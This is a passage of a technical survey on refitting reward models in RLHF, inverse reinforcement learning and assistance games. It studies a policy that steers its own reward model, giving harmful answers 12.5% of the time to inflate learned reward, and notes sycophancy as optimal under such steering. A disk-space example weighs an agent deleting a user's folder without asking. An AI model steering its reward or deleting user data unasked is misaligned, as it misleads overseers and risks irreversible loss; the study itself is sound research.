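The same gradient results from ordinary policy optimisation with a different reward for each response. Gauthier and colleagues derive this first for a simpler setting in which people rate single responses and developers minimise squared error. If u(y) is the rating of response y, the effective reward is

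r̂(y) − k(y) · ( r̂(y) − u(y) ), where k(y) = gᵀ H⁻¹ ∇r̂(y)

and ∇r̂(y) is the gradient of the learned reward with respect to w. The bracket is the error on y. The factor k(y) measures how much the policy's average score would rise if the data pulled the score of y upwards. For comparisons, the formula has the same structure, with an average over a second response from the reference policy.

### How the feedback loop works

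Ordinary training leaves out the steering term. To explain the consequence, Gauthier and colleagues write the learned reward as the true reward plus an error. The policy gradient increases both terms alike, so the policy moves towards responses that the learned reward overrates. Refitting may correct the reward for those responses, but by then the policy has moved to others that few labels cover. They call this failure alignment collapse.

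In the running example, suppose again that C has a learned reward of 5 but is worth 0, so the trained policy answers C 40% of the time. C appears in 74% of this policy's pairs of different responses, compared with 8% under the reference policy, and loses 83% of those comparisons. The next fit therefore corrects the error quickly. But the corrected policy almost never answers C, so only about 2% of the following pairs include it. If a developer trains on the newest labels alone, a lucky win for C could push its reward back up.

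So the error tends to come and go, as long as the labels are correct and the reward model is large enough. It persists if the reward model cannot lower C's score without raising another bad response's score, or if evaluators themselves overrate C. Feedback reinforces the error in the strict sense only in the second case, for instance when people mistake a hidden failure for a success and every round of labels repeats the mistake.

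Gauthier and colleagues prove that ordinary training fails in a simplified case. Responses are vectors, the learned reward is linear, and the policy always outputs the vector that maximises this reward minus a quadratic cost. That vector points in the same direction as the reward's weights, so refitting the reward to its ratings changes the weights' length but never their direction. The policy therefore stays on one line and settles beyond the best point on it. The result depends as much on the lack of variety in the data as on the lack of foresight, because ratings of vectors in other directions would show which direction is better.

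In a simulation with ten-dimensional responses, the true utility was a single smooth peak, and the reward model was a network with two 32-unit layers trained on the 50 most recent responses. The ordinary policy approached the peak and then drifted away, while a policy trained with a version of the steering term reached it. Two simpler changes also worked. Widening the layers to 256 units largely removed the problem, and keeping every past response brought ordinary training close to the peak, although increasing the number kept from 1 to 500 did not reliably help.

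### Does anticipation improve alignment?

Gauthier and colleagues argue that a policy trained with the full gradient corrects itself, because it discounts responses that the reward model overrates. The formula supports this only where k(y) is positive. If k(y) is negative, an overrated response gets a bonus.

Anticipation works perfectly when people rate single responses and the reward model, which includes a freely adjustable constant, is fitted by least squares. The model's average error on the policy's own responses is then zero, so the average learned reward equals the average true reward for every policy. This makes F the true objective, even if the model misjudges individual responses. For a linear model, k(y) is 1 everywhere and the effective reward is u(y).

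Without such a constant, anticipation can do harm. Take a helpful answer with feature 1 and true reward 1, and a harmful answer with feature −1 and true reward −5. The learned reward is a single weight times the feature, and there is no KL penalty. If the policy gives the harmful answer with probability q, the fitted weight is

(1 − q) · 1 + q · 5 = 1 + 4q

because the harmful answer's low rating also makes the slope steeper. The average learned reward is therefore (1 − 2q)(1 + 4q), which is highest at q = 1/8:

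| Policy | Harmful answers | Average learned reward | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0% | 1 | 1 |
| Anticipates the refit | 12.5% | 1.125 | 0.25 |

The anticipating policy gives harmful answers because the ratings of those answers raise the score of the helpful ones. This is steering, and the case satisfies the theory's main assumption, that the fitting loss is strongly convex (curved upwards in every direction, so there is one best fit). Gauthier and colleagues write that a response gets a bonus if producing it pushes the reward model towards overrating it. They also describe sycophancy, where a model tells people what they want to hear, as an optimal strategy for a policy that can steer its reward model.

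Comparisons don't provide the safeguard of a fitted constant, because they leave the level of reward undetermined. For the same reason, the Bradley-Terry loss is not strongly convex unless developers add a term that fixes the level. Neural networks violate the assumption of strong convexity even with that term. In the simulation, the loss curved downwards in some direction at each of the 81 points that Gauthier and colleagues checked.

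To be practical, their method, foresighted policy optimisation, simplifies the exact gradient by ignoring the curvature and replacing the average gradient g with the response's own gradient. The factor k(y) then becomes the squared length of ∇r̂(y), which is never negative, so the method always penalises overrated responses and cannot reward steering of the kind in the table. In the simulation, ignoring the curvature changed the direction of the correction only slightly. Replacing g is the larger conceptual change, because the result is no longer the gradient of a policy that maximises its future learned reward. It instead corrects for errors in the reward, which requires an estimate of those errors.

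### The Llama test

The relaxed version gets the errors from the source of the true preferences, which a real developer could not query so freely. A "lookahead" version estimates the errors from the last two reward models. A response was probably overrated if retraining lowered its score relative to the alternative.

Gauthier and colleagues tested both on Llama-3.2-1B, a model with about a billion parameters. For each of 500 prompts, the policy wrote eight short responses, the method selected one, and training made that response more probable. The reward model then learned from a comparison of the selected response with one from a frozen copy of the original model. The frozen copy also supplied the preferences, based on how predictable each text was under that copy. Another language model, Qwen3.5-9B, judged the trained models' answers to 817 questions from TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions.

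| Comparison | Wins | Losses | Ties | Win rate without ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relaxed version against ordinary training | 440 | 256 | 121 | 63.2% |
| Lookahead version against ordinary training | 242 | 201 | 374 | 54.6% |
| Relaxed version against lookahead version | 446 | 232 | 139 | 65.8% |

The relaxed version's clear lead is weak evidence that foresight helps, because that version used the true preferences about all eight candidates while ordinary training used them for only one pair. A fairer test would give ordinary training the same extra labels. The relaxed model also declined to answer in several of the published examples, and the judge's instructions penalised confident falsehoods but did not mention refusals.

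The lookahead result is more relevant to practice but much less certain. Its p-value is 0.029 in a one-sided test and would be about 0.057 in a two-sided one, and each method was trained only once. The estimate worked fairly well, with the correct sign for 93% of candidates. But the "true" preferences were for predictable text, while the judge scored truthfulness, so a better score doesn't directly show that the policy got closer to its intended goal.

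### Repeated rounds with fresh labels

Wolf and colleagues studied ordinary iterated training without anticipation. They trained a 410-million-parameter policy over four rounds with 70-million-parameter reward models, and used a seven-billion-parameter gold reward model in place of people. Each round added preferences on 1,000 instructions. They ran most settings eight times.

They compared training each reward model on all labels so far, on only the newest labels, and on a sample from all rounds no larger than one round's data. Using all the labels worked best. In the first round, the gold reward fell below zero once the policy's KL divergence from its starting point exceeded about 200, which is the overoptimisation of a fixed reward described earlier. By the fourth round, all three methods kept the gold reward positive even at high divergence. Most gains came within three rounds, and some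 overoptimisation remained.

The fixed-size sample did only slightly better than the newest labels alone. This suggests that using all the labels helps mostly because there is more data, up to four times as much by the last round, and less because the data vary in age. With the small models, averaging the reward models from different rounds was no substitute for pooling the labels, but combining their scores gave nearly the same benefit as pooling when the reward models had 160 million parameters.

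Restarting the policy from the reference model each round was the most reliable choice. When training continued from the previous policy, early overoptimisation was hard to undo, and the average gold reward stayed at or below zero in the last two rounds. Restarting discards earlier policy training but keeps what the reward model learned from the labels. The experiment used a tiny KL penalty (β = 0.0001), so the policies moved much further from the reference than most developers would allow. The benefits of iteration may be smaller under a stronger penalty.

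### Reweighting old labels

Fresh labels cost money. Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, refit the reward to the old ones instead. They multiply each comparison's loss by

[ π(y⁺) π(y⁻) ] / [ π₀(y⁺) π₀(y⁻) ]

so that pairs count in proportion to how likely the current policy is to produce them. This technique is called importance weighting. It addresses misspecification, because a reward model that cannot be right everywhere fits best where its data are concentrated. Unweighted training makes it most accurate on the reference policy's responses, even with unlimited labels, whereas developers need accuracy on the current policy's.

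When the policy answers C 40% of the time, a comparison of B with C counts 55 times as much as one of A with B. This weighting helps if the reward model has to trade accuracy on one pair for accuracy on another, but not if the only label on C is a chance win over B. A model that can score each response separately would give C the same inflated reward with or without the weights, and no weighting can add a missing comparison. Large weights also make the fit depend on a few labels, so the error bound that Ackermann and colleagues prove grows in proportion to the largest weight.

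To control this, they raised the weights in their language-model experiments to the power 0.001, which turns a ratio of 55 into 1.004 and even a ratio of e¹⁰⁰ into only 1.11. At each refit, they also reset the reference policy for the KL penalty to the latest policy. With three rounds of refitting, a one-billion-parameter model's win rate against reference summaries was 73.6%, compared with 62.9% under PPO, averaged over three runs. On a chatbot task with the same size of model, the win rate was 24.5%, compared with 21.3%. The extra refitting increased training time by 19%, from 549 to 653 minutes.

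Much of the gain comes from moving the reference policy rather than from the importance weights. In a single-run comparison on summaries, PPO reached 59.6%, PPO with a moving reference 67.5%, and the full method 71.7%. Moving the reference weakens the penalty. If each round reached its optimum with the same reward, three rounds would give π₀ · exp(3r/β), the best policy for a β one third as large. Ackermann and colleagues tried other values of β for PPO, but none matched the full method, so the weaker penalty doesn't fully explain the gain. But because the weights were so close to equal, the experiments provide little evidence about how well importance weighting itself corrects the reward.

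### Which remedy for which error

| Remedy | What it requires | Reported cost | Error it can reduce |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooling fresh labels | New labels every round | Reward training grows with each round | Poor coverage of the policy's current responses |
| Larger reward model | More computation | Not reported | A reward class too small to express the truth |
| Importance weighting | Old labels and both policies' probabilities | 19% more time than PPO | A fit concentrated on the wrong responses |
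| SAIL's extra gradient | New responses and labels in its stronger versions | 12% to 189% more time than DPO | Neglect of how the policy changes the training pairs |
| Foresighted optimisation | Fresh labels and an estimate of reward errors | One extra gradient calculation per response | Overrated responses that the policy is about to favour |

Developers who can afford new labels should probably start by pooling them with the old ones and restarting from the reference policy, because the new labels add information about responses that nobody had compared. Without new labels, they can use importance weighting, but only if some of the old comparisons involve responses similar to those the policy now produces. Foresighted optimisation has not yet been shown to work better than spending the same effort on more labels or a larger reward model. An exploration bonus addresses a different problem,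 which is that the reward model scores some good responses too low.

All these methods treat the labels as evidence of what people want. If evaluators consistently prefer responses that only look good, pooling makes the reward model more confident in their mistake, and foresighted optimisation adjusts the learned reward towards it.

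## How preference learning relates to inverse reinforcement learning

People also show what they want by how they act. For example, InstructGPT was first trained to imitate demonstrations, which were answers that people had written. Standard practice uses demonstrations to build the reference policy and comparisons to build the reward, although the same preferences presumably produce both kinds of data.

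Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) also treats demonstrations as evidence about the reward. It infers a reward function by assuming that the demonstrated behaviour is more or less good at obtaining that reward. This reverses ordinary reinforcement learning, which derives a policy from a reward.

### An old problem with too many answers

Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, trace the question to Kalman, who asked in 1964 whether one could recover a controller's cost function by watching it act optimally. Russell observed in 1998 that the problem has no unique answer. Even if we know exactly what an optimal agent does in every situation, many rewards are consistent with its behaviour. A constant reward is always one of them, because it makes all behaviour optimal. Ng and Russell (2000) therefore added a rule for choosing among the candidates. They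 assumed that the reward depends only on the state and picked the reward that most clearly separates the observed policy from its alternatives. The reward they recover depends on this rule as much as on the data.

Experts who sometimes choose a worse option reveal more about the reward than experts who always choose the best one. As with preference comparisons, how often they choose the worse option indicates how large the difference in reward is. Ziebart and co-authors built maximum-entropy IRL on this idea in 2008.

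### The maximum-entropy likelihood

As Zhu and colleagues set out, the method assumes that the probability of a whole course of action is proportional to the exponential of its total reward, at least when each action has a certain result. For a language model, a course of action is a complete response. Zeng and colleagues use a version with a reference policy:

π_r(y) = π₀(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z.

This is the best policy for the penalised objective, but here it describes how people write. The log-likelihood of demonstrations y₁, …, yₙ is

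Σ log π_r(yᵢ) = Σ [ log π₀(yᵢ) + r(yᵢ)/β − log Z ].

Suppose the reward is w·φ(y), a weighted sum of features φ(y). The derivative of r(yᵢ)/β with respect to w is φ(yᵢ)/β. Since Z = Σ π₀(y) exp(w·φ(y)/β), the derivative of log Z is the average of φ(y)/β over responses from π_r. The gradient per demonstration is therefore

( average φ in the demonstrations − average φ under π_r ) / β.

Fitting raises the weight of any feature that is more common in the demonstrations than in the current policy's responses, and it stops when the averages match. Zeng and colleagues note that, for a linear reward, this is the dual of finding the highest-entropy policy whose average features equal the demonstrators'. With a reference policy π₀, the solution is instead the policy that matches those averages with the smallest KL divergence from π₀.

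Suppose each response in the running example has its own reward, and 100 demonstrations consist of 37 of A, 63 of B and none of C. If all rewards start at zero, the policy starts at π₀, and the gradient is −0.23 for A, +0.25 for B and −0.02 for C. At the optimum, B's reward is 0.99 above A's, close to the true difference of 1. C's reward falls without limit because C never appears in the demonstrations, just as unanimous comparisons push a reward difference to infinity. This would happen often, since a sample of 100 responses from the best policy has no C 64% of the time.

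The policy's average takes the most computation. Ziebart and co-authors computed it from how often the policy would visit each state, so they didn't have to list every course of action. For a language model, developers have to train a policy on the current reward, sample responses from it, adjust the reward and repeat.

### One form for both kinds of data

Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, describe many kinds of feedback as a noisy choice from a set of options. If s is how consistently the person chooses, the probability of option c is

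exp(s · r(c)) / Σ exp(s · r(c′))

with the sum running over all the options. In a comparison there are two options, and in a demonstration they are everything the person could have done. The same form covers behaviour that nobody intended as feedback. Someone who switches off a robot has chosen the path in which it stops over the path it was about to take.

Zhu and colleagues reach the same connection through rankings. In the Plackett-Luce model, a person ranks K responses by choosing the best of all K, then the best of those left, and so on. With K = 2 this is the Bradley-Terry model. If K includes every possible response and we see only the top choice, it is maximum-entropy IRL. With s = 1 and no reference policy, the example gives:

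| Feedback | Options | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison of A with B | The two responses shown | B wins: 0.731 |
| Ranking of A, B and C | All three, then the remaining two | B, A, C: 0.665 · 0.731 = 0.486 |
| Demonstration | Every response the person could give | B: 0.665 |

Preference learning and IRL use likelihoods of the same form, so results for one carry over to the other. InstructGPT's developers split each ranking of K responses into K(K − 1)/2 separate comparisons. Zhu and colleagues prove that splitting still finds the right reward but uses the data less efficiently than fitting the whole ranking. They also give the first bound on how many demonstrations maximum-entropy IRL needs. The bound grows with the number of possible action sequences, so it is far too large to be useful for text.

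A larger set of options can make a single choice more informative. Jeon and colleagues give the example of a robot crossing a room, whose reward depends on avoiding a rug, keeping the rug clean and reaching a goal. Comparing two paths that both reach the goal gives information only about the rug. A demonstration also gives information about the goal, because the person could have gone elsewhere.

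But nobody observes that larger set, and Jeon and colleagues warn that guessing it wrongly can make the inference worse. Suppose a writer never thinks of B and so writes A. A developer who assumes that the writer considered all three responses will conclude that B is worse than A. If the person had instead been asked to compare A and B, the developer would know that they had seen both.

### When the reference policy matters

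Zeng and colleagues derive comparisons from the IRL policy by assuming that the odds between two responses stay the same when all other options disappear. The probability of preferring y to y′ is then

π_r(y) / ( π_r(y) + π_r(y′) ) = σ( ( r(y) − r(y′) )/β + log( π₀(y)/π₀(y′) ) ).

The Bradley-Terry model has no reference-policy term. The two agree on every pair only if π₀ is uniform, with β = 1 (or rewards rescaled to absorb it). Zeng and colleagues suggest that RLHF is a special case of IRL, which is true only under this condition. The running example does not meet it:

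| Preference | Implied by the IRL policy | Bradley-Terry |
|---|---|---|
| B over A | 0.633 | 0.731 |
| A over C | 0.988 | 0.731 |
| B over C | 0.993 | 0.881 |

Using the wrong formula affects the final policy. If people's comparisons follow the IRL column but the developer fits Bradley-Terry, the learned reward is r + log π₀, so policy optimisation counts the reference policy twice. The trained policy then gives B only 52%, with a regret of 0.029. The opposite mistake is worse. If people follow Bradley-Terry but the developer includes the reference term, that term cancels π₀ out of the trained policy. C then gets 9%, and the regret is 0.208, compared with 0.135 for no training.

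For comparisons, leaving out the reference-policy term seems right, because a person who sees both responses has no obvious reason to favour the one a language model would write more often. For demonstrations, a uniform reference is absurd, because nearly all of the 10⁵¹⁰ or more sequences of 100 tokens are gibberish. For one good response to have an even chance against all of them combined, its reward would have to be higher by about 1,174 (in units of β), and with a gap that large people would almost never get a comparison wrong. So a uniform choice model with a single level of consistency cannot describe both how people write and how they compare. Writers rely on habits of language, which the reference policy at least approximates.

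### Where demonstrations and comparisons differ

The shared formula does not show the difference in skill between writing a good response and recognising one. Suppose again that C is worth 5 with probability 0.1 and 0 otherwise, and that a writer knows which. The writer would produce C 40% of the time if it is worth 5 and 0.4% of the time if it is worth 0. Seeing the writer produce C once raises the probability that it is worth 5 from 10% to 91%, whereas seeing C win one comparison with B raises it only to 47%. Before we know the outcome, we expect one demonstration to raise J by 0.014 and one comparison of C with B to raise it by 0.006.

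If the writer does not know about C, the same calculation gives the wrong answer. Ten demonstrations without C would cut the probability that C is worth 5 from 10% to less than 0.1%, although they contain no evidence about C. Zeng and colleagues also point out that demonstrations usually cost more than comparisons.

Developers can choose what to compare, but they cannot choose what a demonstrator does. If C is really worth 0, a competent writer hardly ever produces it, so demonstrations reveal little about how bad it is. A comparison of C with B carries more than 20 times as much Fisher information about C's reward as one demonstration does. (IRL also assumes that people act only to obtain the reward. Someone who knows that a machine is learning from them may act to teach it, as assistance games allow.)

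In robotics, an IRL method must also know or learn what each action leads to. Within a language model's single response, this is trivial because the next state is the text so far plus one token. Once a user replies or a program returns its output, the method must again account for what follows an action, and what we can identify about the reward also changes.

Cao and colleagues describe exactly what demonstrations leave open. Suppose we know how an expert acts in every state, and that the expert maximises discounted reward plus β times entropy. Take any function v of the state. The reward

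r(s, a) = β log π(a | s) + v(s) − γ E[ v(s′) ]

explains the observed policy π equally well, where s′ is the next state and γ the discount factor. When the episode ends after one response, there is no next state, so all that remains open is one constant per prompt. Comparisons leave the same constant open.

The ambiguity is more serious when there are several steps. Suppose an expert adviser asks a clarifying question before answering 73% of the time. Asking may be worth 1 in itself, or worth nothing but lead to a conversation worth 1 more. The behaviour fits both rewards, and both lead to the same policy as long as questions improve the conversation. But if users stop replying, a model trained on the first reward will keep asking.

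Cao and colleagues prove that observing experts in a second environment can identify the reward up to a constant. This works if the experts have the same reward in both environments, and the environments have different discount factors or actions with sufficiently different effects. In the example, we could also observe the adviser with users who never answer questions. Demonstration datasets for language models rarely include such variation on purpose.

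### Does IRL improve on imitation?

Supervised fine-tuning trains the model to imitate demonstrations yᵢ by finding the policy π that maximises Σ log π(yᵢ). IRL maximises the same sum, but only over policies that are optimal for some reward function. Zeng and colleagues expect this constraint to help the model generalise.

With an unrestricted reward and one response per prompt, however, the constraint excludes no policy π that uses only responses π₀ can produce, because each such policy is the best one for the reward β log(π/π₀). Both methods therefore search the same set of policies for the same maximum, and in the example both end with 37% A, 63% B and no C. The explicit reward also adds no information, since a developer who wants to optimise harder than the demonstrators did can compute the same reward from the fine-tuned policy's log ratios.

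The gradients agree as well. Li, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Getting More Juice Out of the SFT Data*, show that the gradient of the IRL objective is

E[ ∇ log( π(y)/π₀(y) ) ] − E[ ∇ log( π(ỹ)/π₀(ỹ) ) ]

where y is a demonstration and ỹ a response from the current policy. They call it remarkable that the model's own responses appear in an objective that uses only demonstrations. But the second term is zero on average, because a policy's probabilities always add up to 1. The rest is the gradient of supervised fine-tuning. Any advantage of IRL must therefore come from restricting the reward, from regularisation or from how the optimiser works in practice.

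Limiting the size of the reward stops IRL from giving all the probability to the demonstrated response. In an example from Li, Li and colleagues, three responses start out equally likely and the only demonstration is of the third. Supervised fine-tuning gives the third response a probability of 100%. If rewards must lie between 0 and 2β, IRL gives it 79% and the others about 11% each. This protects useful knowledge in the original model, although stopping fine-tuning early would also leave some probability on the other responses.

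Wulfmeier, Bloesch and colleagues (2024), in *Imitating Language via Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, make the regularisation explicit. For each token a in a demonstration, their method minimises

−log π(a | s) + λ · ( v(s) + log π(a | s) − γ v(s′) )²

where s is the text so far, s′ is the text with the token added and v estimates the value of continuing from a text. The first term is ordinary imitation. The bracket is, up to scale, the reward that the policy and v together imply for the token, so the second term discourages large rewards. Setting λ to zero brings back supervised fine-tuning exactly. Wulfmeier and colleagues tested the method on T5 and PaLM 2 models with up to three billion parameters. Task performance was equal or slightly better than with plain imitation, and the outputs were more varied.

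Because generating text is slow, Li, Li and colleagues generate responses once and reuse them for many updates. With reused responses, the second term of the gradient no longer averages to zero, so training pushes the model away from its own earlier responses as well as towards the demonstrations. They also pass the difference through a logistic loss, which changes the gradient further. With the best of several schedules, the average score on six standard benchmarks rose only slightly, from 37.27 to 37.69 for a 1.4-billion-parameter model and from 59.48 to 61.03 for a seven-billion-parameter one.

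Li, Li and colleagues trained models on only the preferred responses in Anthropic's comparison data. Models trained with supervised fine-tuning still gave the rejected responses a higher probability than the preferred ones, while those trained with IRL methods gave them a lower one. So lowering the probability of the model's own samples, as the IRL methods do, seems to help it tell good responses from bad ones.

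Another argument for IRL is that imitation errors can compound on long tasks. An imitator that makes a mistake may land in a situation that no demonstration covers, and then make more mistakes. If each of T steps goes wrong with probability ε and an error spoils every step after it, the expected number of spoiled steps is about εT²/2. For T = 100 and ε = 0.001 this is 5 steps, compared with 0.1 if each error spoiled only one step. Zeng and colleagues use this argument, but they also cite newer work in which imitation did not get worse on longer tasks, provided that training minimises the imitation loss exactly. Nobody can guarantee exact minimisation for a neural network, so it remains unclear whether the argument applies to language models.

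### Self-play fine-tuning

When Zeng and colleagues apply IRL to language models, they fit the reward to pairs in which a demonstration always counts as preferred to the model's own response. They then optimise the policy for that reward and generate new responses for the next round. Self-play fine-tuning (SPIN) removes the separate reward from IRL, as DPO does from two-stage training. It applies DPO's loss to the same kind of pairs, with the previous round's model as the reference policy.

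Zeng and colleagues compared the two methods on a seven-billion-parameter Mistral model already fine-tuned on the UltraChat demonstrations. They used MT-Bench, a test with 80 multi-turn questions. The starting model scored 5.37.

| Method | After one round | After two rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Self-play fine-tuning | 6.16 | 3.29 |
| IRL with a separate reward model | 6.33 | 6.60 |

The methods were close after one round, so the case for IRL here depends on self-play collapsing in the second. That collapse doesn't seem inevitable. Li, Li and colleagues ran self-play, a special case of their own algorithm, on a similar model, and the model's benchmark average rose from 59.48 to 60.32 after one round and to 61.02 after two. The tests differ, but a model as badly damaged as the one in the table would probably have declined on those benchmarks too.

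Both methods could become fragile as they succeed, because once the model writes about as well as the demonstrators, a rule that always labels its responses as worse produces nearly arbitrary labels. A separate reward model may work better here if a reward is easier to learn than a policy, as Swamy and colleagues argue for comparisons.

### A reward with eight features

Wiliński, Liu and Nagpal (2026), in *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans*, restrict the reward far more. Their method, PARED, describes each response by eight numbers: a helpfulness score, a harmlessness score, five topic proportions and the length. A logistic classifier learns to distinguish demonstrations from the policy's responses using these numbers, their squares and their products. The reward is the logarithm of the probability that a response is a demonstration. Despite the title, the demonstrations came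 from AI models. In the main experiment, GPT-5.1 wrote 4,000 of them, half for adults and half for children.

The policy was a three-billion-parameter Qwen model. An AI judge compared each trained version with the original:

| Training | Win rate without ties |
|---|---|
| PARED alone | 72.1% |
| Supervised fine-tuning alone | 79.0% |
| Fine-tuning, then the average of the two quality scores as reward | 73.8% |
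| Fine-tuning, then DPO | 82.0% |
| Fine-tuning, then PARED | 85.8% |

PARED on its own was thus worse than imitation, but it improved a model that had already imitated the same demonstrations. With an unrestricted reward, no further gain would have been possible. Some of the improvement may come from the features rather than the restriction, because they bring in outside information from the 27-billion-parameter model that supplies the helpfulness and harmlessness scores. The demonstrations add more to those scores in some cases than in others. They clearly helped in the table, where optimising the plain average after fine-tuning made the model worse. With a Gemma model, however, the plain average reached 75.9% after fine-tuning and PARED only 61.8%.

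When PARED started from the fine-tuned Qwen model, the win rate improved even though the policy's features moved further from the demonstrators', so closer matching of the demonstrations doesn't explain the gain either.

Restricting the reward did not prevent overoptimisation. When Wiliński and colleagues trained the classifier once and then froze it, the average response grew from 574 to 1,480 tokens and the win rate after fine-tuning was only 58.1%. The classifier had learned that demonstrations were longer, and by the end it usually rated the policy's responses as more expert than the experts' own. Refitting it on recent responses kept the length near 650 tokens and produced the 85.8% win rate in the table. A frozen classifier without length as a feature did almost as well, at 83.7%. Because the classifier used so few features, the developers could identify the cause from its coefficients.

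### Learning from both kinds of data

If demonstrations and comparisons both depend on the reward, developers can fit one reward to both. Li, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Reward and Policy Jointly from Demonstration and Preference Improves Alignment*, call this Alignment with Integrated Human Feedback (AIHF). It maximises

w · Σ log π_r(yᵢ) + Σ log σ( r(y⁺) − r(y⁻) )

where the first sum runs over demonstrations, the second over comparisons, and π_r is the best policy for r. The weight w sets how much the demonstrations count. This is a two-level problem, because evaluating the first sum requires solving for the policy. The algorithm alternates between improving the policy for the current reward and adjusting the reward with the sum of the two gradients. In this form the reference policy affects the likelihood of demonstrations but not of comparisons, which fits the difference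 between writing and comparing described above.

Several methods are special cases:

| Change to AIHF | Result |
|---|---|
| Set w to zero | Standard RLHF, since the reward no longer depends on the policy |
| Leave out the comparisons | Maximum-entropy IRL |
| Replace the reward by DPO's log ratios and search over all policies | Supervised fine-tuning and DPO in one loss |
| Do the same, but pair each demonstration with the model's own response | Self-play fine-tuning and DPO in one loss |

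Li, Zeng and colleagues show that the usual sequence of fine-tuning followed by RLHF instead adds the reward estimates from the two sources. Fine-tuning builds the demonstrators' reward into the reference policy, and RLHF then multiplies that policy by the exponential of the reward from comparisons. If both sources reflect the same r, the result is the best policy for 2r, as if the developer had halved β. In the running example, B gets 82% instead of 63%. The regret is 0.090 measured against the original reference policy, but a developer who wants to stay close to the fine-tuned model, as is usual, would not count this as a loss.

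Adding the estimates also lets a source with little data override one with much more. For example, with a uniform reference policy, 1,000 demonstrations might include 245 of A, 665 of B and 90 of C. If A happens to win a single comparison against B, maximum likelihood on that comparison alone makes A infinitely better, so the sequence produces a policy that never answers B. A joint fit that counts each demonstration and comparison equally only lowers the odds of B to A from 2.71 to 2.70. Li, Zeng and colleagues show that, in general, the joint policy is an average of the policies from the two sources, with weights that depend on how much data each provides. A regularised reward model would also prevent the extreme result, but it would not weight the sources by how much data they provide.

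Joint fitting works well only if the model of the demonstrators is accurate. If writers never think of B, hundreds of their answers can outweigh a few comparisons that correctly favour it. Developers could reduce w, but to choose its value they must judge how well the writers know the alternatives.

Li, Zeng and colleagues found that AIHF beat RLHF with several mixes of demonstrations and comparisons. They used policies of up to 2.8 billion parameters and a reward model as the judge. Zeng and colleagues also report results on RewardBench, which measures how often a reward model scores the better of two responses higher. A Bradley-Terry reward model trained on comparisons alone reached 71.15%, and one trained on comparisons and demonstrations reached 72.63%. Nearly all the gain came from the reasoning category, which rose from 69.22% to 76.75%. Accuracy on the harder chat questions fell by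 about a point.

That test is weak evidence for joint learning in particular. To train the combined reward model, Zeng and colleagues paired each demonstration with a response from the starting model, labelled the demonstration as preferred and added these pairs to the real comparisons. The training therefore used a much larger set of ordinary comparisons, about 200,000 of them synthetic, but did not use the behaviour of a policy trained on that reward model.

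## Assistance games: one policy that learns the goal and acts on it

Fitting one reward to demonstrations and comparisons still leaves learning and acting as separate steps. A deployed assistant could do both at once, because its users keep revealing what they want through requests, corrections and their own work. An assistance game models this situation as a person and a machine working towards the same reward, which only the person knows. The machine has a single policy for asking, acting and waiting.

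### The players and their shared reward

Fern, Natarajan and colleagues (2014), in *A Decision-Theoretic Model of Assistance*, studied an assistant that sees a person's actions but not their goal, such as which folder they are looking for on a computer. They treated the person as part of the environment, with a fixed rule for acting under each goal. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, made the person a second player, who may choose actions partly to teach the machine. Their game has these parts:

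- The state s is everything both players can see, such as the conversation and files so far.
- At each step the person takes an action a_H and the machine an action a_M. Together these determine the probabilities of the next state.
- The hidden parameter θ is the person's goal. It comes from a prior that both players know, but only the person sees its value.
- Both players receive the same reward r(s, a_H, a_M; θ).

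The person's policy π_H can depend on θ, while the machine's policy π_M can depend only on what the machine has seen. Both players want to maximise

V(π_H, π_M) = E[ Σ γᵗ r(s, a_H, a_M; θ) ]

where the sum runs over time steps t and γ discounts later rewards. A best response to a given π_H is the machine policy with the highest V when the person follows π_H. Nothing in V rewards learning for its own sake.

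Finding a best response is a partially observable decision problem. As in Boutilier's problem, θ is the hidden state, but here any action can change both the world and what the machine will learn. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that the machine needs to remember only the current state and its probability distribution over θ.

### Restrictions that bring back the three stages

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also describe a game with two phases. The machine first learns from the person and then acts alone. It gets no new information in the second phase, so its best policy there maximises the mean reward, as in the separation argument. Shah, Freire and colleagues (2020), in *Benefits of Assistance over Reward Learning*, likewise treat reward learning as a special case of assistance in which communication comes first and action second. Standard training follows from four restrictions:

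| Restriction | What it removes |
|---|---|
| The machine only asks at first, and later only acts | Learning while acting |
| The person only answers, according to a fixed choice model | Teaching, and evidence from ordinary behaviour |
| Each task ends after one response, and the objective includes the KL penalty | Planning over several steps |
| The questions are whatever comparisons exist, and developers keep only the best-fitting reward | Choice of questions, and uncertainty about the reward |

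The first three give the joint problem of choosing comparisons and then a policy. Adding the fourth gives RLHF as developers usually run it.

### When to ask, act or wait

Shah and colleagues start from this relationship. A staged learner follows one of the policies open to an assistant, so the best assistant policy has at least as high an expected value as the staged learner, provided that the model of the person is correct and someone can find the best policy. The assistant does strictly better when the ability to learn later changes what it should do now. Their main example is a robot that has to bake a pie for someone who is busy, without knowing which filling they want. It can make the crust first and ask about the filling later.

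A small case shows how the cost of a question matters. A user asks an agent to free up disk space and then goes into a meeting. Deleting a folder of old results is worth 2 if the user no longer needs them and −8 if they do, which the agent thinks has a 10% chance. Leaving the folder alone is worth 0. A question costs c during the meeting and c/4 afterwards, and the delay costs 0.15. The expected values are

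- delete now: 0.9 · 2 − 0.1 · 8 = 1
- ask now: 0.9 · 2 − c = 1.8 − c
- wait, then ask: 1.8 − 0.15 − c/4 = 1.65 − c/4.

| Cost of a question now | Delete now | Ask now | Wait, then ask | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.00 | 1.70 | 1.63 | Ask |
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.80 | 1.40 | Wait |
| 3 | 1.00 | −1.20 | 0.90 | Delete |

The agent should ask at once if c is below 0.2, wait if c is between 0.2 and 2.6, and delete the folder if c is above 2.6. A staged learner that has finished asking questions would always delete it, because the mean reward is positive.

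The case also illustrates the three benefits that Shah and colleagues describe. One is that the agent asks only about what matters to its plan. If the user had a backup, deletion would be worth 2 whether or not the user needed the results, so the agent should not ask, however unsure it was about that need.

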